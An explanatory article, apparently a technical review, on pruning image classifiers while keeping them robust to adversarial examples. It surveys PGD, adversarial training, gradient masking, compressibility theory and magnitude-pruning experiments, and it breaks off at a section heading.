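# Pruning neural networks while keeping them robust to adversarial examples

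## Adversarial robustness and pruning explained

Pruning shrinks a neural network by removing some of its weights, the numbers it learns during training. Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters the input to cause a mistake. For years researchers mostly studied the two separately, and most of the work that combines them concerns image classifiers. Combining them is hard because the usual way of making a network robust works best on large networks.

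People need both pruning and robustness when they run classifiers on small devices that someone has a reason to attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) lists vision for self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection as security-critical uses. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) addresses such applications when computing power is also limited. Memory is often the tightest limit. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (Han, Tran and colleagues, 2015) reports that, on chips of the time, fetching one 32-bit weight took 640 picojoules from external memory and 5 from on-chip memory. A network with a billion connections, run twenty times a second, would use 12.8 watts for external memory access alone, well beyond what a typical mobile device can supply. Chips have improved, but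 a network whose weights fit on the chip still avoids most of that energy use.

### Adversarial examples and how to find them

An image classifier outputs a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose it correctly assigns an image x to class c. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) define an adversarial example as an image z that the classifier assigns to a different class, that is at most a distance ε from x, and whose pixel values are all in the permitted range. The number ε is the perturbation budget.

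Distance here usually means the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The standard test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The usual budget on it is 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift each of the 3,072 values in an image by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, the usual budget is 4/255.

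The budget is an imperfect proxy for a change that leaves the picture's meaning intact. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images that an attack had altered within the 8/255 budget until their best network failed. From this small study, they estimate that about one attacked image in ten no longer fits its original label. A perfect score at 8/255 is therefore not a sensible target, and the ceiling is probably near 90%.

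To find an adversarial example, an attacker who holds the network's weights can turn the machinery of training around. Training uses a loss, L(θ, x, y), which measures how badly the network with weights θ does on image x with true label y, and lowers it by changing the weights. The attacker raises the same loss by changing the pixels. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most common such attack, repeats one update:

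$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and every value then moves by the step size α. The projection Π returns any value more than ε from the original to the limit. The attack normally starts from a random point within ε of the original. Bartoldson and colleagues, for example, train with ten steps of 2/255. If ε = 8/255, a pixel value that starts at its original level can reach the limit in four steps, which leaves six for changes of direction.

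PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst image within the budget, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it found were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, which made PGD a natural tool for training as well as testing.

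### Adversarial training

Adversarial training writes the attacker into the training problem. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, the network should minimise its expected loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_{\infty} \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, with δ as the perturbation, and the outer minimum is the defence. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of training images, the procedure runs PGD against the current weights, then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues justify training on the altered images with Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, because the loss has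 kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments. By the count of Bartoldson and colleagues, a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as long as a regular one.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a network's errors under attack into unaltered images that it misclassifies and images that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, the surface where its predicted class changes. Their training method, TRADES, minimises the sum of two terms, one for accuracy on unaltered images and one that pushes the boundary away from the data. A parameter λ sets the balance between them.

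Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack and perturbation budget. Making a network robust lowers its clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 robust CIFAR-10 models, published up to 2024, with ordinary ones. The most robust model reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% clean accuracy. Part of such a gap reflects differences in architecture, but the clean accuracy of the robust models is still 7.59 points lower on average than that of ordinary networks with the same or a closely related architecture.

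Robust accuracy means little unless we know which attack was used to measure it. A network can look robust only because its gradients don't help the attack find adversarial examples, a problem called gradient masking. For instance, if the network's output scores are extremely large, the computed gradient can round to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow even when adversarial examples are close by. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that 7 of 9 defences at one leading conference relied on such effects; they broke six completely and one partly. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), masking is still among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later fails. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to reduce such errors. It combines four attacks that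 need no tuning: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, another gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs and no gradients. On more than 50 published models, it lowered the measured robust accuracy of 13 by more than ten percentage points. Croce and Hein propose it as a minimum test for new defences.

### Pruning as the choice of a mask

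Suppose a network has p weights. A mask m is a list of p zeros and ones, one for each weight. Multiplying every weight by its entry in the mask, written θ ⊙ m, removes the weights with a zero and leaves the others as they were. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so a network with sparsity s keeps k = p(1 − s) of them, rounded down. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, a survey of the field, state the pruning problem as the search for the mask that does least damage over n training images:

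$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^{p}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta \odot m, x_i, y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|m\|_{0} \le k$$

Here ‖m‖₀ is the number of ones in the mask. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for networks of realistic size. Each mask entry is either zero or one, so there is no gradient to follow, and there are far too many masks to try them all. There are about 17 trillion ways to keep 10 weights out of 100. For a network that keeps a tenth of its 11 million weights, the number of possible masks has about one and a half million digits. Judging the weights one at a time doesn't work either, because it may be possible to remove either of two weights but not both.

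The robust version replaces the ordinary loss with the worst-case loss of adversarial training:

$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^{p}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_{\infty} \le \epsilon} L(\theta \odot m, x_i + \delta_i, y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|m\|_{0} \le k$$

This is harder still, because even comparing two masks now requires attacking every training image under each one. All practical methods avoid this search. Magnitude pruning, the simplest, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, on the assumption that they matter least. Other methods, such as HYDRA, use gradient descent to learn an importance score for each weight, then keep the weights with the highest scores. A third group relaxes the limit on the number of weights, solves the easier problem, and then prunes by magnitude.

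Papers report the amount of pruning either as sparsity (s) or as a compression ratio, which is the original number of weights divided by the number left, or 1/(1 − s). The table shows both measures for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier with about 11 million weights used in many of the CIFAR-10 experiments.

| Sparsity | Compression ratio | Weights left | Storage at 32 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
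| 0% | 1x | 11 million | 44 MB |
| 50% | 2x | 5.5 million | 22 MB |
| 90% | 10x | 1.1 million | 4.4 MB |
| 95% | 20x | 550,000 | 2.2 MB |
| 99% | 100x | 110,000 | 0.44 MB |

Going from 90% to 99% pruning is a bigger step than it looks, because it removes nine tenths of the weights that were left. The storage figures are also a little optimistic, since a sparse network must record where its remaining weights are. Han and colleagues put that overhead at 15.6%.

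### Train, prune, fine-tune

Most pruning methods are based on the three-stage pipeline of Han and colleagues. The first stage trains the dense network, which has all its weights, to learn which connections matter. The second removes every weight whose absolute value falls below a threshold, which they set for each layer as a multiple of the standard deviation of that layer's weights. The third stage, fine-tuning, trains the remaining weights further while the removed ones stay at zero. Fine-tuning starts from the remaining weights' current values, which Han and colleagues found works better than drawing new random ones.

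Fine-tuning after pruning makes it possible to remove many more weights without losing accuracy. In their experiments, AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, kept its accuracy without fine-tuning until about half its weights were gone. With several rounds of pruning and fine-tuning, they reduced it from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy, while a single aggressive cut reduced the number only fivefold. They reduced VGG-16, a larger classifier, from 138 million weights to 10.3 million.

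Those ratios do not apply to every network. About 59 million of AlexNet's 61 million weights were in its three fully connected layers, where every input feeds every output, and the two largest of these could lose 91% of their weights. The convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, kept between 35% and 84% of theirs. ResNet-18 consists almost entirely of convolutional layers, so it has far fewer of the fully connected weights that were easiest to prune in AlexNet. Han and colleagues also measured only clean accuracy. To adapt the pipeline to robust networks, researchers generally replace ordinary training with adversarial training in the first and third stages, and many also change the rule for choosing which weights to prune in the second.

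### When to prune, and what to remove

Piras and colleagues found 26 methods that aim to make a network both pruned and robust, and they sort them first by when they prune. Fifteen prune after training, much as just described. These methods start from a fully trained robust network, which someone may already have.

Six prune before training, although the search for a good mask usually involves some training of its own. The method then discards the weights from that search, resets the surviving connections to their original random values (or, in some versions, to new ones), and trains the sparse network. The idea comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, the claim that a dense network contains small subnetworks that can match its performance when trained alone.

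The remaining five prune during training. They adjust the weights and the mask together in a single run, and they can restore connections they removed earlier. To keep the sparsity constant, such a method regrows one weight for each additional weight it prunes. These methods do not require training a dense network first, but each run is more demanding than ordinary adversarial training.

A second choice is whether to remove individual weights or larger units. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero but leaves the weight matrices the same shape, so ordinary processors gain only limited speed. Structured pruning removes whole filters or channels, which makes the layers smaller and faster on any hardware. Because this removes useful weights along with useless ones, unstructured pruning tends to preserve accuracy better at equal sparsity. Unstructured pruning is also more common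 in research: 21 of the 26 methods offer it and 13 offer structured pruning, with some offering both. The type of pruning behind a result matters for deployment, since 99% unstructured sparsity does not make a network a hundred times faster on a standard chip.

The last choice is how to distribute the pruning across layers. Layer-by-layer (or local) pruning removes the same share of weights from each layer. Global pruning fixes only the total number of weights removed and lets the share differ between layers. In the version of ResNet-18 common on CIFAR-10, the first layer has 64 filters and only 1,728 weights. Removing 99% of the weights from every layer would leave it with 17, so most of its filters would be empty. A global method can keep more weights in that layer and remove more from others.

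### Why the two aims conflict

Mądry and colleagues use geometry to argue that robust networks need more weights. They picture two classes of points on a plane, separated by a straight line. A square around each point represents all the images within the attacker's budget. The line cuts through some of the squares, and any point in a square that falls on the wrong side is an adversarial example. A boundary that avoids all the squares has to bend around them, and a network needs more capacity to represent a boundary with more bends.

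Their experiments support this. They trained a series of small convolutional networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, doubling the size each time. With ordinary training, small networks learned to classify the digits accurately, but with adversarial training against PGD, they gave the same answer for every image. Adversarial loss fell as the networks grew. Later studies found a similar pattern on harder images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation (2026)* sums up several of them by saying that robust accuracy depends on capacity much more than clean accuracy does, under the same training protocol. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 million to 316 million weights, and their best model reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. That model also trained on 300 million synthetic images, so its accuracy isn't due to size alone.

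More weights do not always make a network more robust. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPE*, cite earlier work in which shrinking the last stage of a network sometimes improved its robustness. In their own experiment, a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training reached 51.70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack, while a network that started smaller and grew during training reached 56.94% with about 21% fewer weights. Their method also smooths the loss during training, which the first network's training did not, so the growth explains only part of the gain. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that robustness depends only on the number of weights.

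Capacity may matter for two reasons, which the experiments with small networks do not separate. A small network may be unable to represent a robust boundary, or it may be able to represent one but fail to find it in training. Pruning after training relies on the second explanation. The dense network finds the boundary, and pruning then looks for a much smaller set of weights that can represent it. This has worked well for clean accuracy, and Piras and colleagues describe most weights as essential for finding a good solution during training but superfluous afterwards. They expect fewer weights to be superfluous in a robust network, because the boundary that the remaining weights must preserve is more complicated. If they are right, a robust network should begin to lose accuracy at a lower sparsity than an ordinary network of the same size.

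## Whether pruning by itself helps or harms robustness

Pruning an ordinarily trained network does not make it robust. At the usual budget of 8/255, a good attack fools such a network on most images, whether or not it has been pruned. At smaller budgets, pruning has raised robust accuracy in some published results and lowered it in others. *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that ordinary fine-tuning recovered no robustness in pruned networks trained only on unaltered images.

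### A linear example

A classifier with a single layer is enough to produce both answers. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products, and predicts class +1 if the sum w·x is positive and class −1 if it is negative. For an input with true label y, the margin y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is right. An attacker who may shift every input value by up to ε does the most damage by moving each one against the sign of its weight, which lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ| per weight. The worst-case margin is therefore

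$$y(w \cdot x) - \epsilon\|w\|_1$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The classifier withstands every permitted attack on x exactly when this number is positive.

Take w = (2, 1, 0.5, 0.5), ε = 0.1 and y = +1, and prune the two smallest weights.

| Input x | Weights | w·x | ε‖w‖₁ | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1, −0.3, −0.1) | all four | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| (0.3, 0.1, −0.3, −0.1) | two largest | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
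| (0.1, 0.05, 0.4, 0.3) | all four | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| (0.1, 0.05, 0.4, 0.3) | two largest | 0.25 | 0.3 | −0.05 |

Pruning reduces the damage an attacker can do from 0.4 to 0.3 for both inputs. On the first input, the two small weights contributed −0.2 to the sum, so removing them also helps by raising the sum by 0.2. On the second, they contributed 0.35, so removing them lowers the sum by much more than the 0.1 reduction in damage, and the classifier becomes vulnerable. It still classifies the unaltered second input correctly, so a test of clean accuracy would not reveal the vulnerability.

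Removing a single weight wᵢ changes the worst-case margin by ε|wᵢ| − y wᵢxᵢ. The margin improves when the input value supports the correct class by less than ε, the amount the attacker can take away, whatever the size of the weight. Magnitude pruning limits how much each removal can change the margin, but being small does not by itself make a weight more likely to be harmful.

### Early claims and single-step attacks

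The same sum of absolute weights appears in an early theory of sparsity and robustness by Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*. They study attacks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of size ε where PGD takes many small ones. Against a linear classifier that is the best possible attack, if we ignore the limits on pixel values. For two equally common classes, each classified with accuracy t, they prove that accuracy under FGSM is at most

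$$\frac{t}{2} \cdot \frac{w^{\top}(\mu_{+1} - \mu_{-1})}{\epsilon \|w\|_1}$$

where μ₊₁ and μ₋₁ are the averages of the correctly classified inputs in each class. Pruning lowers ‖w‖₁ and so tends to raise this ceiling. It also changes the numerator, just as it changed w·x in the example, and a higher ceiling doesn't guarantee higher accuracy beneath it. The result is specific to ℓ∞ attacks, too. For ℓ2 attacks, which limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation, Guo and colleagues find no such link with sparsity in linear classifiers.

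For deep networks, they bound the local Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the gap between two class scores can change per unit of change to the input near a given image. Their bound falls as sparsity rises, but it assumes that each weight is removed independently at random, whereas actual pruning methods choose weights by size or by a learned score. In their proof sketch, the bound appears to fall because sparsity makes it more likely that every unit in the last hidden layer is switched off. The scores then no longer depend on the image, so the network resists attacks but is useless as a classifier.

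In experiments by Guo and colleagues, moderate sparsity improved the robustness of deep networks, but extreme sparsity reduced it. They also mention two experimental studies from about the same time, one by Wang and colleagues, that reached opposite conclusions about pruning.

Jordao and Pedrini (2021) made the strongest claim in favour of pruning in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, proposing it as a defence that needs no adversarial training. They removed filters or layers from ordinary networks, then fine-tuned the pruned networks on unaltered images. Removing 10% of the filters in ResNet56, a 56-layer classifier, raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 from 21.60% to 25.28%, and its clean accuracy by 0.60 points. Five rules for choosing the filters gave gains between 3.00 and 4.29 points. But the result depended on the architecture. On VGG16, filter pruning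 lowered accuracy under FGSM by 2.21 points.

FGSM was their only gradient-based attack, and it is too weak a test to support the claim. (They also tried blurring, contrast changes and blacked-out patches, which don't target a particular network.) *Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026) ran FGSM and ten-step PGD on the same ordinarily trained ResNet-50 at 8/255. The network kept 65.12% accuracy under FGSM and 5.66% under PGD. A gain of four points against FGSM could easily vanish against PGD, because FGSM takes a single step along the gradient at the original image and doesn't account for how the gradient changes away from that image.

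Two other findings of Jordao and Pedrini make explanations such as training noise or a slightly misdirected attack plausible. When they trained the pruned ResNet56 from scratch, the gain under FGSM was 1.64 or 3.64 points depending on the number of epochs, so the training schedule mattered about as much as the pruning. When they removed filters one at a time without fine-tuning, removing any of about 80% of the filters gave a gain under FGSM and lowered clean accuracy by no more than one point. Almost any small disturbance probably makes a single-step attack a little less accurate, since it is hard to believe that four fifths of a network's filters each make it less robust.

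### Random pruning as a defence

Dhillon and colleagues (2018) built a defence called stochastic activation pruning, which removes some activations (the values that one layer passes to the next) instead of weights, so the network gets no smaller. Each time the network processes an image, the method randomly selects which activations to keep, favouring large ones, and scales them up to compensate for the ones it drops. An attacker therefore sees a different gradient on each run, and a step that works against one selection may fail against the next.

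This randomness hides the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. In their study of obfuscated gradients, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke the defence by averaging the gradient over several random selections at each step of the attack and following that average, which recovers a direction that works against most of them. Guo and colleagues also classed stochastic activation pruning as gradient masking that same year.

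Fixed pruning involves no randomness, so this attack offers no advantage against it, but a pruned network may still mask its gradients in other ways.

### Attacks made on the dense network

An attacker may not have the pruned network. For example, a company might download a public classifier, prune it and ship only the pruned version, while anyone can still download the original. The attacker can then make adversarial examples on the original, dense network and try them on the pruned one.

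The 2023 paper *Establishing a Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* tested pruned versions of popular architectures, none of them adversarially trained, against a range of attacks. The adversarial examples were made on the dense networks, and the pruned networks were about as robust to them as the dense ones. The paper concludes that compression does not undermine robustness. That is fair for an attacker who has only the dense network, but examples made on one network are usually less effective on another. An attacker who has the pruned weights can do more damage, and the benchmark doesn't measure how much.

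Jordao and Pedrini do give both numbers, although only for FGSM. The pruned ResNet56 was 32.73% accurate on examples made on its dense version and 25.28% accurate on examples made on the pruned network itself. They take the difference as evidence that pruned networks do not inherit the weaknesses of their dense parents. However, the pruned ResNet56 was 70.25% accurate on examples made on MobileNetV2, an unrelated architecture, which suggests that most of what fools the dense network still fools the pruned one. Keeping the pruned weights secret therefore offers little protection if the dense weights are public.

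### Why a network that is easy to prune can be easy to attack

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, give the most detailed account of when the two aims conflict. They study compressibility, a property that a network has before anyone prunes it. A list of numbers θ is compressible if its few largest entries account for nearly all of it. Let θₖ be the same list with everything except the k largest entries set to zero. The list is compressible to within τ if

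$$\frac{\|\theta - \theta_k\|_q}{\|\theta\|_q} \le \tau$$

where q sets the norm that measures size. (Their symbol for τ is ε, which here already means the perturbation budget.) A second number, the spread β, describes how uneven the large entries are: the k-th largest is 1 − β times the largest. The lists (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1) both lose a seventh of their total when only two entries remain, but the first has a spread of 0.8 and the second a spread of zero.

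Barsbey and colleagues apply this definition to a layer's weight matrix W in two ways. For neuron compressibility, the list contains the sum of the absolute weights in each row of W, where each row corresponds to a neuron or filter. If a few rows dominate, removing the other neurons has little effect. For spectral compressibility, the list contains the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches inputs along its main directions. If a few singular values dominate, a much simpler matrix can replace W.

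The largest row sum, written ‖W‖∞, is the most that any output of the layer can change when every input changes by at most one. It does for a layer what ‖w‖₁ did for the linear classifier. The first theorem bounds it by

$$\|W\|_{\infty} \le \frac{1-\tau_{\nu}}{1-\beta_{\nu}} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{h k_r} + h\tau_r}{k_{\nu}} \cdot \|W\|_F$$

The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, measures the overall scale of the weights. The factors before it describe how the weights are arranged. The layer has h neurons, of which k_ν dominate, with tail τ_ν and spread β_ν, while k_r and τ_r describe the large weights within each row. The bound grows when fewer neurons dominate or the spread among them is wider, and shrinks when each row has fewer large weights. A similar bound for ℓ2 attacks grows as fewer singular values dominate, but it has no term for sparsity within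 rows.

A layer with four inputs and four neurons shows how the effect of pruning depends on which weights remain. If all 16 weights equal 0.25, the Frobenius norm is 1 and every row sums to 1. Setting 12 weights to zero and raising the other four to 0.5 gives 75% sparsity and keeps the Frobenius norm at 1. If the four remaining weights are in the same row, that row sums to 2, and an attacker's influence on the layer's output can double. If each row keeps one weight, every row sums to 0.5 and the influence halves.

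The increase in this example comes from raising the surviving weights, since deleting weights can never increase a row's sum. The danger that Barsbey and colleagues describe therefore arises mainly in training, when a penalty concentrates the weights in a few rows to prepare the network for pruning, or in fine-tuning after pruning. Pruning a network trained with this penalty removes rows that mattered little and keeps the sensitive ones.

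To bound the sensitivity of a whole network, they multiply the bounds for its layers and correct for alignment, because the strongest direction coming out of one layer may not match the strongest direction into the next. For a two-class problem with the usual logistic loss, the average loss under an ℓ∞ attack is at most

$$\text{clean loss} + \epsilon\,\hat{L}\,\|C\|_1$$

where L̂ is the bound for the hidden layers and C holds the weights of the final layer. With no hidden layers, the extra term becomes ε‖w‖₁, the penalty in the linear example. On a small network that separates the digits 0–4 from 5–9, the bound was about ten times too high, but it tracked the actual gap between the two losses closely (a correlation of 0.947). A large upper bound doesn't prove that an attack exists, so the case against compressible networks rests mostly on experiments.

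### What the experiments on compressibility found

Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with a single hidden layer on MNIST and added a penalty that concentrates its singular values. They held the Frobenius norm fixed, so only the arrangement of the weights could change. A stronger penalty made the network easier to compress and much easier to attack. To check the mechanism, they attacked two CIFAR-10 networks, one ordinary and one compressible, on 100 images. Attacks on the ordinary network used all of its 20 strongest directions, while attacks on the compressible network concentrated on a few. An attack with access only to the network's output scores also found those few directions, but it took about 200 steps on an image where PGD took six.

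The effect also appeared in larger networks. They mostly tested ordinarily trained ones with AutoPGD, one of the gradient attacks in AutoAttack, at 2/255, because most of these networks have no accuracy left to compare at the full budget. They fine-tuned a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, on photographs of house numbers, and prepared it for pruning by penalising it for using many neurons. With no penalty, it reached 38.4% robust accuracy and 88.9% clean accuracy. With the strongest penalty, robust accuracy fell to 8.3%, but clean accuracy fell only to 87.5%, so checking clean accuracy alone would have missed the loss of robustness.

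Gradient masking makes networks look more robust than they are, so it is unlikely to explain why the compressible networks looked less robust. The pattern also held under both the full AutoAttack and the gradient-free Square Attack alone. It persisted with adversarial training, though all the networks were more robust overall.

Compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, in which one perturbation fools the network on many images. Making all the weights larger increased vulnerability to ordinary adversarial examples but not to universal ones, which fits the idea that compressibility creates a few weak directions shared by all inputs. The weakness also carried over to new tasks. When the researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, froze them and fitted new final layers for CIFAR-10, the networks with more compressible layers were again easier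 to attack.

Some of their results went the other way, which helps explain the earlier disagreement. A penalty on individual weights, which makes the weights within each row sparse, offset the harm from neuron compressibility under ℓ∞ attacks but did nothing to offset the harm from spectral compressibility under ℓ2 attacks. The standard form of the penalty on whole neurons slightly improved robustness at very low strengths, because it also shrinks the weights overall. At higher strengths, the harm from concentrating the weights outweighed this benefit and robustness fell. Both the small gains from light pruning and the losses from heavy pruning in earlier studies fit this account, though nobody has rerun those studies to check.

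Training for compressibility can still be useful despite this conflict. In a comparison of two adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, the one trained for compressibility started with lower clean and robust accuracy but lost considerably less of it as the researchers removed more filters. It did not match the other network's unpruned accuracy at any level of pruning. The researchers also found two ways to soften the trade-off. One is to remove filters until each layer loses the same share of its total weight, so that layers with more redundancy lose more filters. The other is to keep the largest filters in each layer similar in size during training, which reduces the spread β.

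### A sparse network that looked more robust

The most striking recent result in favour of pruning alone comes from Sazdar and colleagues, although their main aim was to build classifiers that still work on a style of image absent from the training data, such as cartoons. Their method freezes the weights of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and learns only which of them to keep. For each weight, it compares the gradients from the different styles in the training data. If the gradients push the weight in the same direction, the weight probably encodes something common to all styles, and the method becomes more likely to keep it. Otherwise, the method becomes more likely to remove it.

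On PACS, a set of images in seven classes and four styles, accuracy depended greatly on which weights were pruned. The dense network correctly classified about 84% of images in an unseen style. At 80% sparsity without fine-tuning, accuracy was 46.92% with magnitude pruning and about 86% with the new method. Sazdar and colleagues then attacked the dense network and the 80% sparse one with PGD. The table shows the accuracy of both networks under attack, for styles that were in the training data and for the unseen style.

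| Budget | Dense, training styles | Sparse, training styles | Dense, unseen style | Sparse, unseen style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.98% | 96.19% | 84.37% | 85.20% |
| 0.5/255 | 81.04% | 91.37% | 61.67% | 75.87% |
| 1/255 | 64.98% | 84.98% | 46.12% | 65.00% |
| 2/255 | 35.52% | 69.32% | 24.38% | 46.24% |
| 4/255 | 15.67% | 40.67% | 11.69% | 21.85% |
| 8/255 | 5.66% | 12.41% | 4.44% | 4.06% |

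At 2/255, the sparse network's accuracy is nearly twice that of the dense one. At 8/255, both have very low accuracy, and the sparse network has no advantage on the unseen style. The gains are smaller on OfficeHome, which has 65 classes. At 2/255, accuracy on its training styles rises from 19.11% to 34.49%.

The attacks are too weak to establish that the sparse network is "intrinsically more resistant", as Sazdar and colleagues put it. They used only FGSM and PGD, with five PGD steps at budgets up to 1/255 and ten above that. Piras and colleagues consider a single attack with default settings unreliable even for networks built to be robust. The results pass two basic checks: PGD does more damage than FGSM, and accuracy falls towards zero as the budget grows. The gradients are therefore of some use to the attacks, but they could still be partly masked. At 2/255, switching from FGSM to PGD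 lowered the dense network's accuracy by 45 points and the sparse network's by only 19. The sparse network may really be harder to attack, or ten steps may be too few to find its adversarial examples.

PGD may have overstated the gain in robustness. The method learns its mask by lowering the classification loss on the training styles, which can make the network more confident on them and so flatten the loss that PGD follows. At 2/255, the gain was larger on the training styles (33.8 points) than on the unseen style (21.9 points), as this explanation would predict, although a real improvement could produce the same pattern. AutoAttack would be a good way to distinguish a real improvement from a failure of PGD, since it includes Square Attack and a version of PGD whose loss is insensitive to the scale of the scores.

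The theory of Barsbey and colleagues makes some real gain plausible. The method removes individual weights and leaves the rest unchanged, so the row sums in every layer can only fall. Sazdar and colleagues suggest instead that weights tied to a particular style are also the ones that attacks exploit, but they acknowledge that the two properties are distinct. Their attack experiments compare only the dense network with the finished sparse one. They cannot separate the effect of removing style-specific weights from that of sparsity or extra training, because they don't include a version that learns its mask but ignores the differences between styles.

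## Removing the smallest weights from a robust network

The simplest way to get a small robust network is to train a large one adversarially, remove its smallest weights, and train the rest adversarially again. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks*, tested this procedure on CIFAR-10:

1. Train the dense network adversarially, with ten PGD steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.
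2. Remove a small share of the weights, starting with the smallest.
3. Fine-tune the remaining weights adversarially for five epochs (passes through the training data), with a learning rate a hundred times lower than at the start of training.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 40 times, until the network reaches the target sparsity.

The table compares the dense networks with versions pruned to 90% sparsity and fine-tuned in different ways. WRN-28-5 is a 28-layer Wide ResNet with five times as many filters per layer as the basic design. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack.

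| Network and measure | Dense | Pruned, no fine-tuning | Pruned, ordinary fine-tuning | Pruned, adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, clean | 81.6% | 10.0% | 86.1% | 78.4% |
| VGG16, robust | 43.3% | 10.0% | 22.9% | 39.8% |
| WRN-28-5, clean | 85.1% | 10.2% | 88.1% | 84.5% |
| WRN-28-5, robust | 42.6% | 7.8% | 12.1% | 39.7% |

Without fine-tuning, the pruned networks do no better than guessing among ten classes. Adversarial fine-tuning brings robust accuracy back to within 3.5 points of the dense network's. Ordinary fine-tuning gives the highest clean accuracy but loses much of the robustness. In one case, VGG16 at 50% sparsity, it lowered robust accuracy from 40.0% straight after pruning to 31.8%.

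At higher sparsity, pruning reduces the accuracy of robust networks more than that of ordinary ones. Sehwag and colleagues later used magnitude pruning as a baseline for HYDRA, their method that learns which weights to keep. At 99% sparsity, magnitude pruning lowered the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained VGG16 from 95.1% to 86.1%. For an adversarially trained VGG16, clean accuracy fell from 82.7% to 63.2% and robust accuracy from 51.9% to 34.1%. This is consistent with Piras and colleagues' expectation that a robust network has fewer superfluous weights.

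### Why a small weight can matter

How much a weight contributes to the output depends on the activation it multiplies as well as on its size. A weight of 0.01 on an activation of 20 adds 0.2 to the next unit's sum, while a weight of 0.1 on an activation of 1 adds only 0.1.

Small weights can also keep a network robust by cancelling the effect of larger ones. Suppose an input value x reaches two hidden units that each pass it on unchanged, and the output is 0.5 times the first unit minus 0.4 times the second. The output is then 0.1x, so an attacker who shifts x by 0.1 changes the output by 0.01. Magnitude pruning removes the second unit's output weight first, which leaves an output of 0.5x, and the same attack now changes the output by 0.05. If x is close to zero in most unaltered images, clean accuracy will barely change.

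This could not happen in the single-layer classifier described earlier, where removing a weight always reduced the damage an attacker could do. With hidden layers, an input value reaches the output by many routes, and pruning can remove one that was offsetting another. Adversarial training rewards a network whose output changes little when an image is slightly altered, so robust networks plausibly rely on such cancellation, although the experiments here don't measure it directly. HYDRA's masks provide some indirect evidence, since they drop the smallest weights but keep some fairly small ones over larger ones.

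*Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that magnitude pruning can remove a weight that would have become important after other weights were removed. Pruning in 40 small steps reduces this risk, but a weight removed by mistake in an early step stays at zero.

### Training a small network from scratch

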